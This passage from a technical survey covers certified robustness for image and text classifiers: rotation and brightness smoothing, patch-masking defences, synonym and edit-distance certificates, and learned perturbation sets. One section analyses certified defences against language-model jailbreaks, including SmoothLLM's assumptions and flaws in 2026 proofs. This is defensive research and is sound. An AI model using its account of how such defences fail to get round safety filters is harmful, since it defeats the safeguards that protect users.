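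This speed allows smaller pieces, which increase the number of certified images more than better enclosures do. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces DeepG's straight lines with piecewise linear bounds. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, with the range split into six-degree pieces, this raised the number of certified images from 86 to 91 out of 100. Super-DeepG kept the straight lines but used one-degree pieces, and certified 98 images, which was every image that the network classified correctly.

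On a CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues had trained for boxes, FGV and Super-DeepG both certified about 63% of images in about a second each. FGV had to split the range from −10 to 10 degrees into 100,000 pieces, while Super-DeepG needed 1,600. On a network without this training, FGV certified at most 23% of images, however small the pieces.

### Smoothing over brightness

Randomized smoothing can also add noise to the parameters of a transformation. Suppose the attacker adds a constant b to every pixel value, so that φ(x, b) = x + b. The defender makes each noisy copy by drawing one random shift from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ and adding it to every pixel. An attack then only changes the mean brightness shift of the copies from 0 to b.

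The argument for Gaussian noise in pixels therefore applies unchanged, but in one dimension instead of thousands. If a share p of the votes goes to "day", the label is safe for every shift with

|b| < τΦ⁻¹(p).

With τ = 0.4 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.51. A shift of 0.4 needs a share of just over 84%. For an ImageNet photograph, this shift has an ℓ2 length of about 155, more than fifty times the largest radius in Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's ImageNet results.

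Li, Weber and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.4 and certified 70.0% of ImageNet photographs against shifts of up to 0.4. The smoothed network's ordinary accuracy was 72.2%, so the guarantee covered nearly all the photographs it classified correctly. An undefended network's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 18.4% under attack.

The proof works because two brightness shifts in a row amount to a single one. Li, Weber and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if it always has this property, that is, if

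φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ(β)),

where γ is a smooth, one-to-one function that may depend on α. The attacker applies α, the defender applies the random β, and γ gives the distribution of the combined parameter. For brightness, γ(β) is simply α + β. Gaussian blur works the same way if α and β are the squared widths of the blur. Since blurring can only increase, the noise needs no negative values, and Li, Weber and colleagues found that exponential noise certifies more blur than Gaussian noise.

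Small details of φ can break this property. Real image files clip brightness at 1, which the formula x + b leaves out. With clipping, raising a pixel of brightness 0.9 by 0.3 and then lowering it by 0.3 gives 0.7, so the two shifts don't cancel. The proof for x + b therefore does not cover clipped pictures, and "brightness changes of up to 0.4" is not precise enough for this proof because it doesn't specify whether brightness is clipped. Similarly, translation is resolvable if the program fills the empty border with a reflection of the picture, but not if it fills the border with black, because the part that leaves the frame is then lost.

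### Rotation and interpolation error

Rotation is not resolvable on a grid of pixels, though it would be if pictures were continuous. Each rotation blends neighbouring values, so rotating by 15 degrees twice gives a blurrier picture than rotating by 30 degrees once. If the defender smooths over random angles and the attacker submits a rotated picture, the classifier votes on pictures that have been interpolated twice. None of these were in the vote on the original, so the simple argument about moving the centre of the cloud fails.

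Li, Weber and colleagues call rotation differentially resolvable, which means that a resolvable transformation can turn any rotated version of a picture into any other. For rotation, they add arbitrary pixel values. For example, the picture at 7.1 degrees is the picture at 7 degrees plus some change δ, and if δ is small enough, ordinary smoothing with Gaussian pixel noise can handle it.

The method covers the curve of rotated pictures with small ℓ2 balls. The defender rotates the photograph by a series of sample angles and computes the certified ℓ2 radius around each result. Let R be the smallest of these radii. The defender also bounds the interpolation error M, the greatest distance from any picture on the curve to its nearest sample. If all the samples get the original label and M is less than R, every picture on the curve gets that label.

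For the half-black, half-white picture, sampling every quarter of a degree puts every rotated image within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.2 of a sample, so 81 samples cover the range from −10 to 10 degrees. With pixel noise of standard deviation 0.5, each sample needs just over Φ(0.2/0.5), or about 66%, of the votes.

That calculation used the picture's simple shape. For a real photograph, the defender has to bound M by computation. TSS compares pictures at a second, finer set of angles between the samples, then adds an allowance for the angles in between. The allowance comes from a limit L on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle:

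L = sum over pixels of 2 × (distance from the centre) × (local contrast) × (local maximum brightness).

TSS computes this sum for each interval between samples and uses the largest. Pixels far from the centre move faster when the image rotates, but a pixel's brightness can change quickly only where neighbouring pixels differ, so a uniformly grey region adds nothing to the sum.

Black padding that enters the frame at the corners could change a pixel's value abruptly, so TSS blacks out everything outside the largest centred circle. This removes about a fifth of a square picture and also makes the certificate independent of how the attacker fills the corners.

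Using two sets of angles reduces the computation needed. In one CIFAR-10 setting, TSS used 556 sample angles and about 200 finer ones in each gap. It took a vote over up to 10,000 noisy copies at each of the 556 sample angles, but only compared images at the finer ones. On ImageNet, certification still took 200 to 2,000 seconds per image.

### Certified accuracy under rotation

| Dataset | Rotation | FGV | Super-DeepG | TSS |
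|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 94.2% | 98% | at least 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 63.2% | 65% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | – | – | 63.6% |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | 17.4% | 18% | – |
| ImageNet | ±30° | – | – | 30.4% |

Each column uses different networks. FGV's networks were trained for its boxes, and its TinyImageNet network is a WideResNet, a fairly large image classifier. Super-DeepG's MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks are small convolutional networks that Balunović and colleagues trained adversarially on transformed images, while its TinyImageNet network had no geometric training. TSS smooths networks that were trained with added noise. Its MNIST figure covers rotations of up to 50 degrees, which include the smaller rotations.

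Each of Super-DeepG's figures comes from only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little. On the 100 CIFAR-10 images that Balunović and colleagues used, FGV also reached 65%. The original DeepG paper reports 87.8% for this setting, but it counts only correctly classified images. TSS has higher figures on CIFAR-10 and is the only one of the three with results on full ImageNet, but its certificates are statistical, with a 0.1% chance of error.

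Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed network classified only 46.2% of unrotated photographs correctly. Under the strongest rotation attacks it scored 37.8%, hardly better than the undefended network's 37.0%. For changes of scale of up to 30%, the undefended network did better, with 49.8% against 36.4%. In these two cases, smoothing provides a proof but little or no extra resistance to known attacks.

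### Combined transformations

An attacker can compose transformations, for example by rotating a photograph and then brightening it. If each step has a formula, the possible results form another parametrised set, with more parameters than either step alone.

Li, Weber and colleagues write a change of brightness b followed by a change of contrast k as eᵏ(x + b). Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

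e^(k₁+k₂) (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂),

which has the same form, so the composition is resolvable. But the attacker's contrast change k₁ has rescaled the defender's brightness noise b₂. The proof has to correct the vote for this before it can use the usual argument. With changes of up to 40% in both brightness and contrast, TSS certified 61.4% of ImageNet photographs, while attacks reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero.

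Rotation, brightness and a small ℓ2 change can also be certified together. The defender adds pixel noise with standard deviation σ and brightness noise with standard deviation τ. If the attacker may rotate the picture, shift its brightness by up to b and then make any change of ℓ2 length up to r, the label is safe when

R > √( (M + r)² + (σb/τ)² ).

The interpolation error M and the extra change r add up because both are changes to pixels. Brightness has its own noise, so it enters as a separate direction. With M = 0.2, r = 0.05, b = 0.2 and σ = τ = 0.5, R has to exceed 0.32 instead of 0.2, and the required share of the votes rises from 66% to 74%. Without the brightness noise, the brightness shift alone would count as a change of ℓ2 length 11 on a CIFAR-10 picture.

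TSS certified 55.2% of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 30 degrees, brightness shifts of up to 0.2 and ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.05. Attacks reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0.4%.

Li, Weber and colleagues include the ℓ2 change to simulate an attacker who carries out the transformation imprecisely. A radius of 0.05 allows for little imprecision, since rounding a CIFAR-10 image to whole brightness steps typically changes it by about 0.06 in ℓ2 norm.

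For data that consist of points in space, such as laser scans or molecules, rotation involves no interpolation. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) uses classifiers that by design give the same answer for every rotation of the points. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the smoothed classifier keeps this property. Its ℓ2 certificate then extends to every rotation of every point set in the ball, with no limit on the angle and no sampling. This method does not work for images, because rotating an image by ten degrees and back does not restore the original.

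### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance is an alternative to norms of pixel differences. It measures the least work needed to turn one picture into another by moving brightness, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Moving a bright dot ten pixels to the side takes ten times as much work as moving it one pixel, although both changes have the same ℓ1 norm. A Wasserstein ball contains all the pictures that the attacker can reach within a given limit on work.

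If distance is the number of steps along rows and columns, the attacker's plan is a list of flows between neighbouring pixels, and the work is the sum of their sizes. The new picture is x + Aδ, where δ lists the flows and the fixed matrix A gives the net flow into each pixel. The Wasserstein ball therefore lies inside a parametrised set whose parameters δ fill an ℓ1 ball. Applying one set of flows after another is the same as applying their sum, so this transformation is resolvable, and adding uniform noise to the flows gives a certificate by the earlier argument for ℓ1.

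The three-pixel classifier from the first section shows how the set differs from an ℓ1 ball. With weights (1, 2, 2), moving brightness from the second pixel to the first lowers the score by 1 per unit of work, and no other move lowers it faster. The score of 0.6 is therefore safe for any amount of work below 0.6. The true limit is 0.7, because the second pixel holds only 0.5 and the rest has to come from the third, which is twice as far from the first. The enclosure gives only 0.6 because it allows negative brightness.

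### What made these sets certifiable

Rotation has long had a formula, so a missing formulation was not the obstacle here. However, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues describe the exact set of rotated pictures as intractable to compute. DeepG and TSS made progress by bounding how fast a picture changes with the angle, which let them use a finite number of samples to prove a result for every angle. They needed an explicit φ, including the interpolation and padding, to derive this bound. This supports the claim by Dai and colleagues that certified defences need a rigorous description.

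The number of parameters largely determines how much computation certification takes. If a defender divides the range of each parameter into ten pieces, rotation alone needs ten proofs, while rotation with scaling, brightness and contrast needs 10,000. The Wasserstein ball has thousands of parameters, but successive changes add up, so the defender can use noise instead of dividing the ranges. Successive rotations on a pixel grid do not add up in this way, and rotation is manageable mainly because the attacker chooses only one angle.

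## Patches, word substitutions and prompts

A sticker on a road sign covers only a small part of the picture, but an attacker can print anything on it. Researchers model this as a patch attack, in which the attacker picks a small square anywhere in the picture and gives its pixels any values. The rule defining the attack set is that the attacker chooses one position from a list and changes only the pixels there. Attacks on text also need rules of this kind, because a small number such as 8/255 can be added to a pixel value but not to a word.

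### One box for each position

A 2 by 2 patch fits into a 32 by 32 picture in 31 × 31 = 961 positions. For each position, the permitted pictures form a box, because the values under the patch range from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. The attack space is the union of these 961 boxes.

The defender has to use a separate box for each patch position. A single box around the whole union would contain every possible picture, because every pixel lies under the patch in some position and would therefore range from 0 to 1.

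*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certified defence against patches. For each patch position, the defence runs interval bound propagation on the box of images that a patch there could produce, which gives a lower bound on the right label's lead over each wrong label. The image is certified if all these bounds are positive.

The researchers wanted a proof because they had just broken two defences that tried to find and suppress the patch. One kept 78% accuracy on ImageNet photographs against an attacker who ignored the defence, but 14% against an attacker who accounted for it.

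Running all 961 boxes for every training picture is slow. A small network that Chiang and colleagues trained this way on CIFAR-10 took 56 hours of processor time and reached a certified accuracy of 39.9%. With ten random positions per picture, training took less than an hour and certified accuracy was 35.6%. Such shortcuts made it practical to train a larger network, which reached a certified accuracy of 51.9% and an accuracy of 65.8% on unaltered pictures. For a 5 by 5 patch, the best results were 30.3% certified accuracy and 47.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The shortcuts affect only training, and the certificate still requires a pass through the network for every position.

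A single pass can sometimes cover a large number of boxes. Chiang and colleagues also considered an attacker who may change any four pixels of a handwritten digit, adjacent or not. There are more than 15 billion ways to pick four pixels out of 784, and each gives a separate box. But each neuron in the first layer receives a weighted sum of the pixels, and no pixel can change by more than 1, so four changes can move the sum by at most the total of its four largest absolute weights. One calculation per neuron therefore covers all the boxes, and ordinary interval bound propagation handles the remaining layers. Certified accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 91.5% against a 2 by 2 patch, even though the four-pixel attacker can make every change the patch attacker can.

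Other defences limit how much of the network a patch can affect. Suppose a network processes a 32 by 32 picture only in windows of 9 by 9 pixels, and each of the 576 possible windows votes for a label. A 5 by 5 patch touches at most 13 × 13 = 169 windows. If the winning label leads by more than 338 votes, no patch can overturn it, wherever it is and whatever it shows. BagCert, from *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021), also relies on small windows. It certified 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures against 5 by 5 patches, and processed all 10,000 test pictures in 43 seconds. But small windows give the network little context, and on ImageNet such defences classified at most about 55% of unaltered photographs correctly.

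### Masking the patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a certified defence against patches that is designed to work with any classifier. The defence covers parts of the picture with blank squares, or masks, and compares the classifier's answers, without bounding anything inside the network.

The masks must be large enough and close enough together that at least one of them completely covers the patch in every possible position. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels takes up about 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph and can be in 37,249 positions. A set of 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, each shifted at most 33 pixels from the next, is enough to cover all of them.

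PatchCleanser chooses a label as follows:

1. It classifies the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask. If all the answers under that first mask now agree with its own, it returns that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label.

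A photograph has a certificate if the classifier labels the unaltered version correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. The proof relies on the fact that once a mask covers the patch, the patched photograph is identical to the unaltered one under the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly.

Step 1 cannot return a wrong label, because at least one of the 36 answers is correct. Step 2 cannot either, because if a mask leaves part of the patch visible and gives a wrong answer, one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer, which breaks the agreement. Step 3 cannot return a wrong majority label, because the answer from the mask that covers the patch would have differed from the majority, passed the test in step 2 and ended the procedure there.

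With 36 masks, there are 666 pairs to check. The proof needs only the list of possible patch regions and a guarantee that the masks cover them, so it holds whatever the patch shows.

Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against the 2% patch and classified 83.9% of unaltered photographs correctly. For the best earlier defence, the figures were 26.0% and 54.6%. Even against a patch half as wide and half as high as the photograph, they certified 20.5%.

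The method also works against patches of other shapes if the masks can cover them. An attacker who can use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the photograph has thousands of shapes to choose from, but Xiang and colleagues prove that every one fits inside at least one of six mask shapes. A rectangle of 10 by 50 pixels, for example, fits inside a mask of 12 by 83. Certified accuracy on 500 photographs was 49.8% against all these rectangles and 68.2% against a 1% square.

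Two patches on the same photograph are harder to defend against than one. The defender needs a pair of masks to cover them, so it has to check every combination of four masks instead of two. With 36 masks, there would be about 82,000 combinations instead of 666. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of photographs against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square.

In all these cases the attack set has an exact description, and the limit on certification is how accurately the classifier reads masked inputs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic signs with two ordinary classifiers, which often misread masked signs. After the classifiers were trained on masked signs, the same procedure certified 53.5% and 60.0%, with the attack set and the proof unchanged.

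A deployed system may receive a picture that already has a patch on it. The inverse set is easy to describe, because if x′ differs from x in one square, then x differs from x′ in the same square. But PatchCleanser's test cannot certify x′ if the patch has changed the classifier's answer, because the mask that covers the patch changes the answer back. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this by checking up to four masks at a time. On ImageNet photographs that the classifier misread because of a 16-pixel patch, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate in 35.1% of cases, while PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, did so in none. On unaltered photographs, PatchCURE had the higher certified accuracy, at 63.5% compared with 57.8% for MRCert.

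### Whether patch defences count as union defences

The patch attacker picks one of 961 boxes and uses only that one, so the attack set is a union of those boxes. By that definition, Chiang and colleagues had a certified defence against a union in 2020, and Xiang and colleagues certified a union of thousands of rectangle shapes a year later. Yet Dai and colleagues list patch defences as defences against a single attack, and name only MMR-Universal as a certified defence against several.

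Since T(x) can be any set, the notation allows the same 961 boxes to be described as one attack space or as 961. Patches differ from unions of norm balls in the work that the proof requires. The 961 boxes differ only in position, so one method certifies them all, and learning to resist a patch in one corner helps a network resist patches in the other corners. Balls for different norms often have neither advantage.

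The shortage of defences against unions therefore applies to unions that combine different kinds of attack. It does not show that defending against unions is infeasible in general.

A defender could combine the two kinds of proof. Suppose a photograph has a PatchCleanser certificate, and the classifier also has an ℓ∞ certificate for each of the photograph's 36 masked versions. A small change to the whole photograph then cannot break the agreement in step 1, so the label is safe on the union of the patch set and the ℓ∞ ball. If all 666 doubly masked versions have ℓ∞ certificates, the PatchCleanser proof still holds when the attacker uses both changes at once. The mathematics is easy, but each photograph would need hundreds of certificates from a network large enough to classify masked ImageNet images.

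### Synonym lists

The simplest attack set for text gives each word a list of permitted replacements, which includes the word itself. For a sentence of n words, the set is the product of the lists:

T(x) = S(x₁) × S(x₂) × … × S(xₙ).

The attacker picks one entry from each list. With 20 words and five options per word, this gives 5²⁰ sentences, or about 95 trillion. A computer that classified a million sentences a second would need three years to check them all.

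In a product, however, the attacker's choice for one word does not restrict the choice for another, which can make the worst case easier to find. Suppose a program judges film reviews by adding up a score for each word, and "a moving film" is positive if the total is above zero. The options for "moving" are "moving" (0.8), "touching" (0.7) and "emotional" (0.2). Those for "film" are "film" (0), "movie" (−0.1) and "picture" (0). Adding the lowest score for each word gives the lowest total, 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the review stays positive. This takes six look-ups instead of scoring all nine possible sentences. For the 20-word sentence, it would take 100 look-ups instead of scoring 95 trillion sentences.

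Interval bound propagation can use the same property for neural networks, which do more than add up scores. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues put a box around the vectors of each word's options and pass the 20 boxes through the network together. The boxes contain all 95 trillion sentences, along with many vectors that belong to no word. The networks they trained with these bounds were 75% accurate on film reviews under attack.

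A replacement should fit its context, but if the context includes the attacker's other replacements, the options for one word depend on the choices for the rest, and the attack set is no longer a product of per-word lists. Jia and colleagues therefore judge each option against the original sentence, which preserves the product structure that the proof uses.

Limiting the number of replacements makes the set much smaller. If the attacker may replace at most three of the 20 words, only 76,081 sentences remain, and a defender could run the model on all of them. For longer texts and larger limits, Xu and colleagues, who developed the general bounding software, use a word-by-word method that finds the worst case without listing the sentences.

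### Match-and-replace rules

Synonym lists leave out typing errors, missing words and changes in length. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) let the user write the attack set as a short program made of rules. Each rule matches a piece of text and lists what may replace it. Each rule also has a budget, the maximum number of times the attacker may use it.

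A user might write these three rules:

| Match | Replace with | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| A word with an entry in the synonym list | Any synonym in the entry | 2 |
| Two neighbouring letters | The same letters in reverse order | 2 |
| "The", "a" or "an" | Nothing | 1 |

The set T(x) contains every text the attacker can produce within the budgets using replacements that do not overlap. It is a composition because the attacker can use all three rules on the same sentence. For a sentence of 20 words and 100 letters, with four synonyms per word, two synonym substitutions and two letter swaps alone give up to about 14 million texts.

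The rules specify details that a phrase such as "small typing errors" leaves out. For instance, the attacker cannot swap a letter within a synonym that another rule has just inserted, because the replacements would overlap.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni used the rules mainly for training. Their method searches for a damaging use of some rules and puts boxes around the results of the others. The search can miss damaging uses, so this training gives no certificate. They measured robustness by running the trained models on every text in sets small enough to list.

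Their follow-up, *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021), gives the proof for networks that read a text from left to right. Such a network keeps a running summary of what it has read. The verifier keeps one box for each position in the text and each possible use of the budgets so far. That box contains every summary the network could have at that point. The verifier can build each box from earlier ones, so the work depends on the number of positions and budget combinations, not on the number of texts. Deletions and insertions cause no special difficulty because the verifier tracks positions in the original text.

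### Edit distance and random deletion

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. Like a norm ball, an edit-distance ball has a radius, but Gaussian noise cannot certify it because a string cannot change by a fraction of a letter. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses random deletion instead. The smoothed classifier takes many copies of the input, deletes each character with probability p, classifies what is left of each copy, and takes a vote.

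Suppose the attacker replaces r characters. In a share pʳ of the copies of the original text, deletion happens to remove all r characters that the attacker would replace. In the same share of the copies of the altered text, it removes all r replacements. What remains of the two texts is identical, so the classifier's votes on these copies are the same. If the right label has a share v of the votes on the original, at most 1 − v of all the votes go against it. On the altered text, the right label therefore keeps a share of at least

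pʳ − (1 − v).

With p = 0.9 and v = 0.99, this is 0.52 for six replacements and 0.47 for seven, so the certified radius is six. Replacements are the worst case, so the certificate holds for any mixture of six edits.

If the attacker can only delete characters, the label is safe for up to 37 deletions. Every copy of the shortened text could also have come from the original, so deletions add nothing new to the vote. If the attacker can only insert characters, the limit is again six, so the direction of the edits matters, as it did for the inverse set.

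The method was effective on malware, where the input is a program file and the characters are bytes. Huang, Marchant and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes. Most strings within that distance are probably broken files that no attacker would use, but a proof that covers more than an attacker can do is still valid.

The drawback is that the classifier receives only fragments of its input. At p = 0.9 it receives one character in ten, which may be enough to recognise a malicious file but is rarely enough to determine a sentence's meaning.

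### Certificates for prompts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful response anyway. Certificates against jailbreaks usually concern a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a filter flags the prompt, because no one has a precise description of all acceptable responses.

Most of these certificates cover a harmful request plus a bounded change to its text, such as extra words at the end, a limited number of insertions or a few altered characters. Erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), is the simplest. If the attacker may add up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end, erase-and-check runs a filter on the prompt and on the 20 versions with one to 20 tokens removed from the end, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of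 these is the original request, so if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check flags every extended version too.

This proof holds for any added tokens, however the attacker chose them, provided the filter recognises the unaltered request. A defender can test that condition on examples. If the attacker may instead insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions to check grows quickly. A prompt of 100 tokens with up to three insertions requires more than 166,000 checks. More checks also give the filter more chances to flag a fragment of a harmless prompt.

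### SmoothLLM's assumption

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are harmful. It resembles randomized smoothing, but its guarantee assumes that the suffix, the text that the attacker appends to the request, is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. Simple counting then gives the probability that the random changes alter enough of the suffix to make the jailbreak fail.

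In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models. The attack success rate fell steadily as more characters changed but did not reach zero. In one setting, the curve they fitted to the results levels off at 4.3%.

As Kumarappan and Mehrotra restate the assumption, the jailbreak must fail for every suffix that differs from the attack suffix in at least k places, even those that random changes would almost never produce. So if two very different suffixes both work for the same request, neither is k-unstable for any reasonable k.

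The replacement, (k, ε)-instability, allows for some failures of the defence. The attack may still succeed on at most a share ε of the random copies in which at least k characters of the suffix have changed. In the paper's main example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 at random, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05. The probability that at least six changes fall in the suffix is 97.8%, so each copy defeats the attack with a probability of at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 93%. With ten copies and a majority vote, the defence should then succeed more than 99.99% of the time.

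That figure is only as reliable as ε, which comes from a curve fitted to the average success of known attacks. The definition applies to each suffix separately, so an average over many suffixes does not show that every suffix meets it. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives in 5% of its copies, in which case voting would almost always stop the attack. But it could also mean that one suffix in 20 survives in all of its copies, and the defence would then fail 5% of the time however many copies it used.

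Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes during an attack. This attacker is weaker than the fully informed one that Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that attacks designed against the defence are possible in theory, and that the values they fitted may not carry over to other attacks and models.

Neither version of the assumption describes an attack set in the usual sense. In the game that Dai and colleagues define, T is fixed before the defender trains a model, and anyone can check whether an altered input belongs to T(x). Whether a suffix is k-unstable depends on the model under attack, so no one can tell from the text alone. A new attack that produces sturdier suffixes would get through the defence without contradicting the theorem, because those suffixes would fall outside its assumption. The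 result can help an engineer estimate risk from known attacks, but it does not certify the defence against an attacker who can choose any suffix.

### Two proposals from 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) return to a guarantee over a stated set of attacks in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. The attacker may change up to R tokens of the user's message but not the fixed template around it. The defence shows the model a random selection of the message's tokens, hides the rest, and asks whether the request is safe. It repeats this for many selections and takes a vote. A selection that contains no changed tokens gives the same answer as it did before the attack, so the defender only has to count the selections that do contain them.

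The printed test for the radius requires too small a lead. Let P be the probability that a random selection contains none of the R changed tokens. The attacker can influence a share 1 − P of the votes, and each vote that changes sides narrows the lead by two votes. A sound test must therefore require a lead of more than 2 − 2P, but the paper's formula and algorithm require only 1 − 2P.

Suppose a message has ten tokens, each selection keeps nine, and the vote is unanimous. If the attacker changes one token, P is 0.1. The printed test requires a lead of 0.8, so it certifies the result, even though nine in ten selections contain the changed token and could all switch their votes. The correct threshold is 1.8, which no vote can reach. If each selection keeps only two of the ten tokens, the corrected test can certify a unanimous vote against two changed tokens, but the model then has to classify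 the message from two tokens.

The attack set that the paper announces also differs from the one it measures. Cheng and colleagues say that the attacker may insert and delete tokens, but their distance compares messages position by position, so it applies only to messages of equal length and excludes attacks that add a suffix. In experiments, they report that the success rate of one family of attacks on Llama-3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This may well reflect a useful defence, but the result applies only to the attacks tested.

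In a conversation, the attacker has several turns. If the model stays safe with a probability of at least 0.95 in every turn, whatever has happened before, it stays safe for ten turns with a probability of at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to improve on this bound. They represent the state of a conversation as a point in space and measure its distance from an unsafe region. Under their persistence condition, each turn has a probability of at least β of being safe and keeping a stated fraction of that distance. They conclude that the conversation stays safe for k turns with a probability of at least βᵏ.

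Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement when β is larger than p, the worst-case probability of staying safe for one turn. By their own definitions, β can never exceed p, because the condition has to hold for every safe state and every permitted attacker, and a turn that meets it is by definition safe. A larger β can appear only if the two numbers come from different estimates. In their experiments, they estimate persistence by sampling, which cannot establish that the condition holds for every state and attacker.

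Their other bound, which groups similar conversation states and treats movement between groups separately, does not have this flaw. But it also needs worst-case probabilities for each group, which can only be estimated from a sample of conversations.

Liu and colleagues state clearly that their formal guarantee covers small changes to each message, with an edit distance of five characters in the main experiments. It does not cover attacks that steer a conversation through the meaning of the messages. Their experiments on such attacks show only that the ones they tried did not push safety below the computed bound.

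### Why "all paraphrases" has no agreed definition

People who worry about jailbreaks or reworded reviews usually have in mind the larger set of all texts with the same meaning. None of the rules above describes this set, and there are several reasons to doubt that any rule could.

Whether two phrases mean the same thing depends on the purpose. "The patient denies chest pain" and "the patient has no chest pain" are interchangeable in casual conversation, but a doctor may want to distinguish them because the first only records what the patient said. A program that sorts reviews into good and bad can treat "not bad" and "good" alike, but one that assigns star ratings probably shouldn't.

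Small differences in meaning also add up. "Cool" can pass for "chilly", "chilly" for "cold" and "cold" for "freezing", but "cool" does not mean "freezing". If a paraphrase of a paraphrase always counts as a paraphrase, the set grows until it contains texts that nobody would accept as paraphrases of the original. Otherwise, someone has to decide where to stop, and reasonable people will choose different places.

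Defining the attack set T(x) as every text that deserves the same label as x does not help either. Deciding which texts belong would require a rule that gives the correct label for any text, and such a rule would make the classifier unnecessary.

Jailbreaks make the difficulty worse, because the altered prompt need not resemble the original. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Feiyue Xu, Hongsheng Hu and colleagues define a jailbreak as any transformation of a harmful prompt, and count it as successful if the response fulfils the original intent. They do not show the judge the altered prompt, because its wording may have changed too much to reveal that intent. This definition is workable for scoring attacks, but as a description of an attack set it allows every possible prompt, so a certificate would have to prove that no prompt can get the model to fulfil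 the request.

The claim by Dai and colleagues is therefore much stronger for paraphrases than for patches. A patch set has an exact description, and better classifiers have raised certified accuracy without changing it. The set of paraphrases has no exact description that a verifier could use. Synonym lists, rewriting rules and edit distances are precise substitutes, but they leave out ordinary rewordings. For example, the synonym set of a 20-word sentence can contain 95 trillion versions and still exclude the one that swaps the sentence's two halves.

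## Attack sets learned from data

Nobody has a formula for how fog or evening light changes a photograph, but examples are easy to collect. A fixed camera can photograph the same street in clear weather and again in fog. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a neural network on such pairs of clean and altered photographs until it can alter photographs itself. They define the attack set as everything the network can produce within a stated limit.

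### A generator in place of a formula

The network is a conditional variational autoencoder. A plain autoencoder has two networks that are trained together. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the picture from it. In the conditional version, both networks also receive the clean picture, so the latent vector only has to record how the altered picture differs from it, such as how thick the fog is.

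The decoder of a plain autoencoder may produce nonsense for latent vectors that did not occur in training. A variational autoencoder reduces this problem by adding noise. For each latent number, the encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from a random draw from that distribution. A third network, the prior network, receives only the clean picture and predicts which latent vectors are likely for it. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt picture plus a penalty, the KL divergence, which grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior network's.

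The definition of the attack space uses only the prior network and the decoder g, which now serves as a generator of altered pictures:

T(x) = {g(x, μ(x) + u·σ(x)) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε}.

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the prior network's means and standard deviations, so u gives each latent number's distance from its mean in standard deviations. This is a parametrised attack space, like the set of rotated pictures, but the transformation is a trained network and its parameter is a list of numbers instead of one angle.

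For example, a generator with a single latent number u might learn to simulate fog by mixing the photograph with white, where the share of white is 0.3 + 0.1u. With ε = 2, the attack space contains every version of the photograph with between 10% and 50% white.

### Two criteria for a learned set

A trained generator need not resemble real fog, so Wong and Kolter state two properties that a good set should have.

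The necessary subset property holds with error δ for a real pair, a clean picture x and its altered version x̃, if T(x) contains a picture within distance δ of x̃. In the fog example, the nearest match in the set to a real photograph with 60% fog has 50% fog. A pixel with a clean brightness of 0.2 has a brightness of 0.68 in the real photograph and 0.60 in the match.

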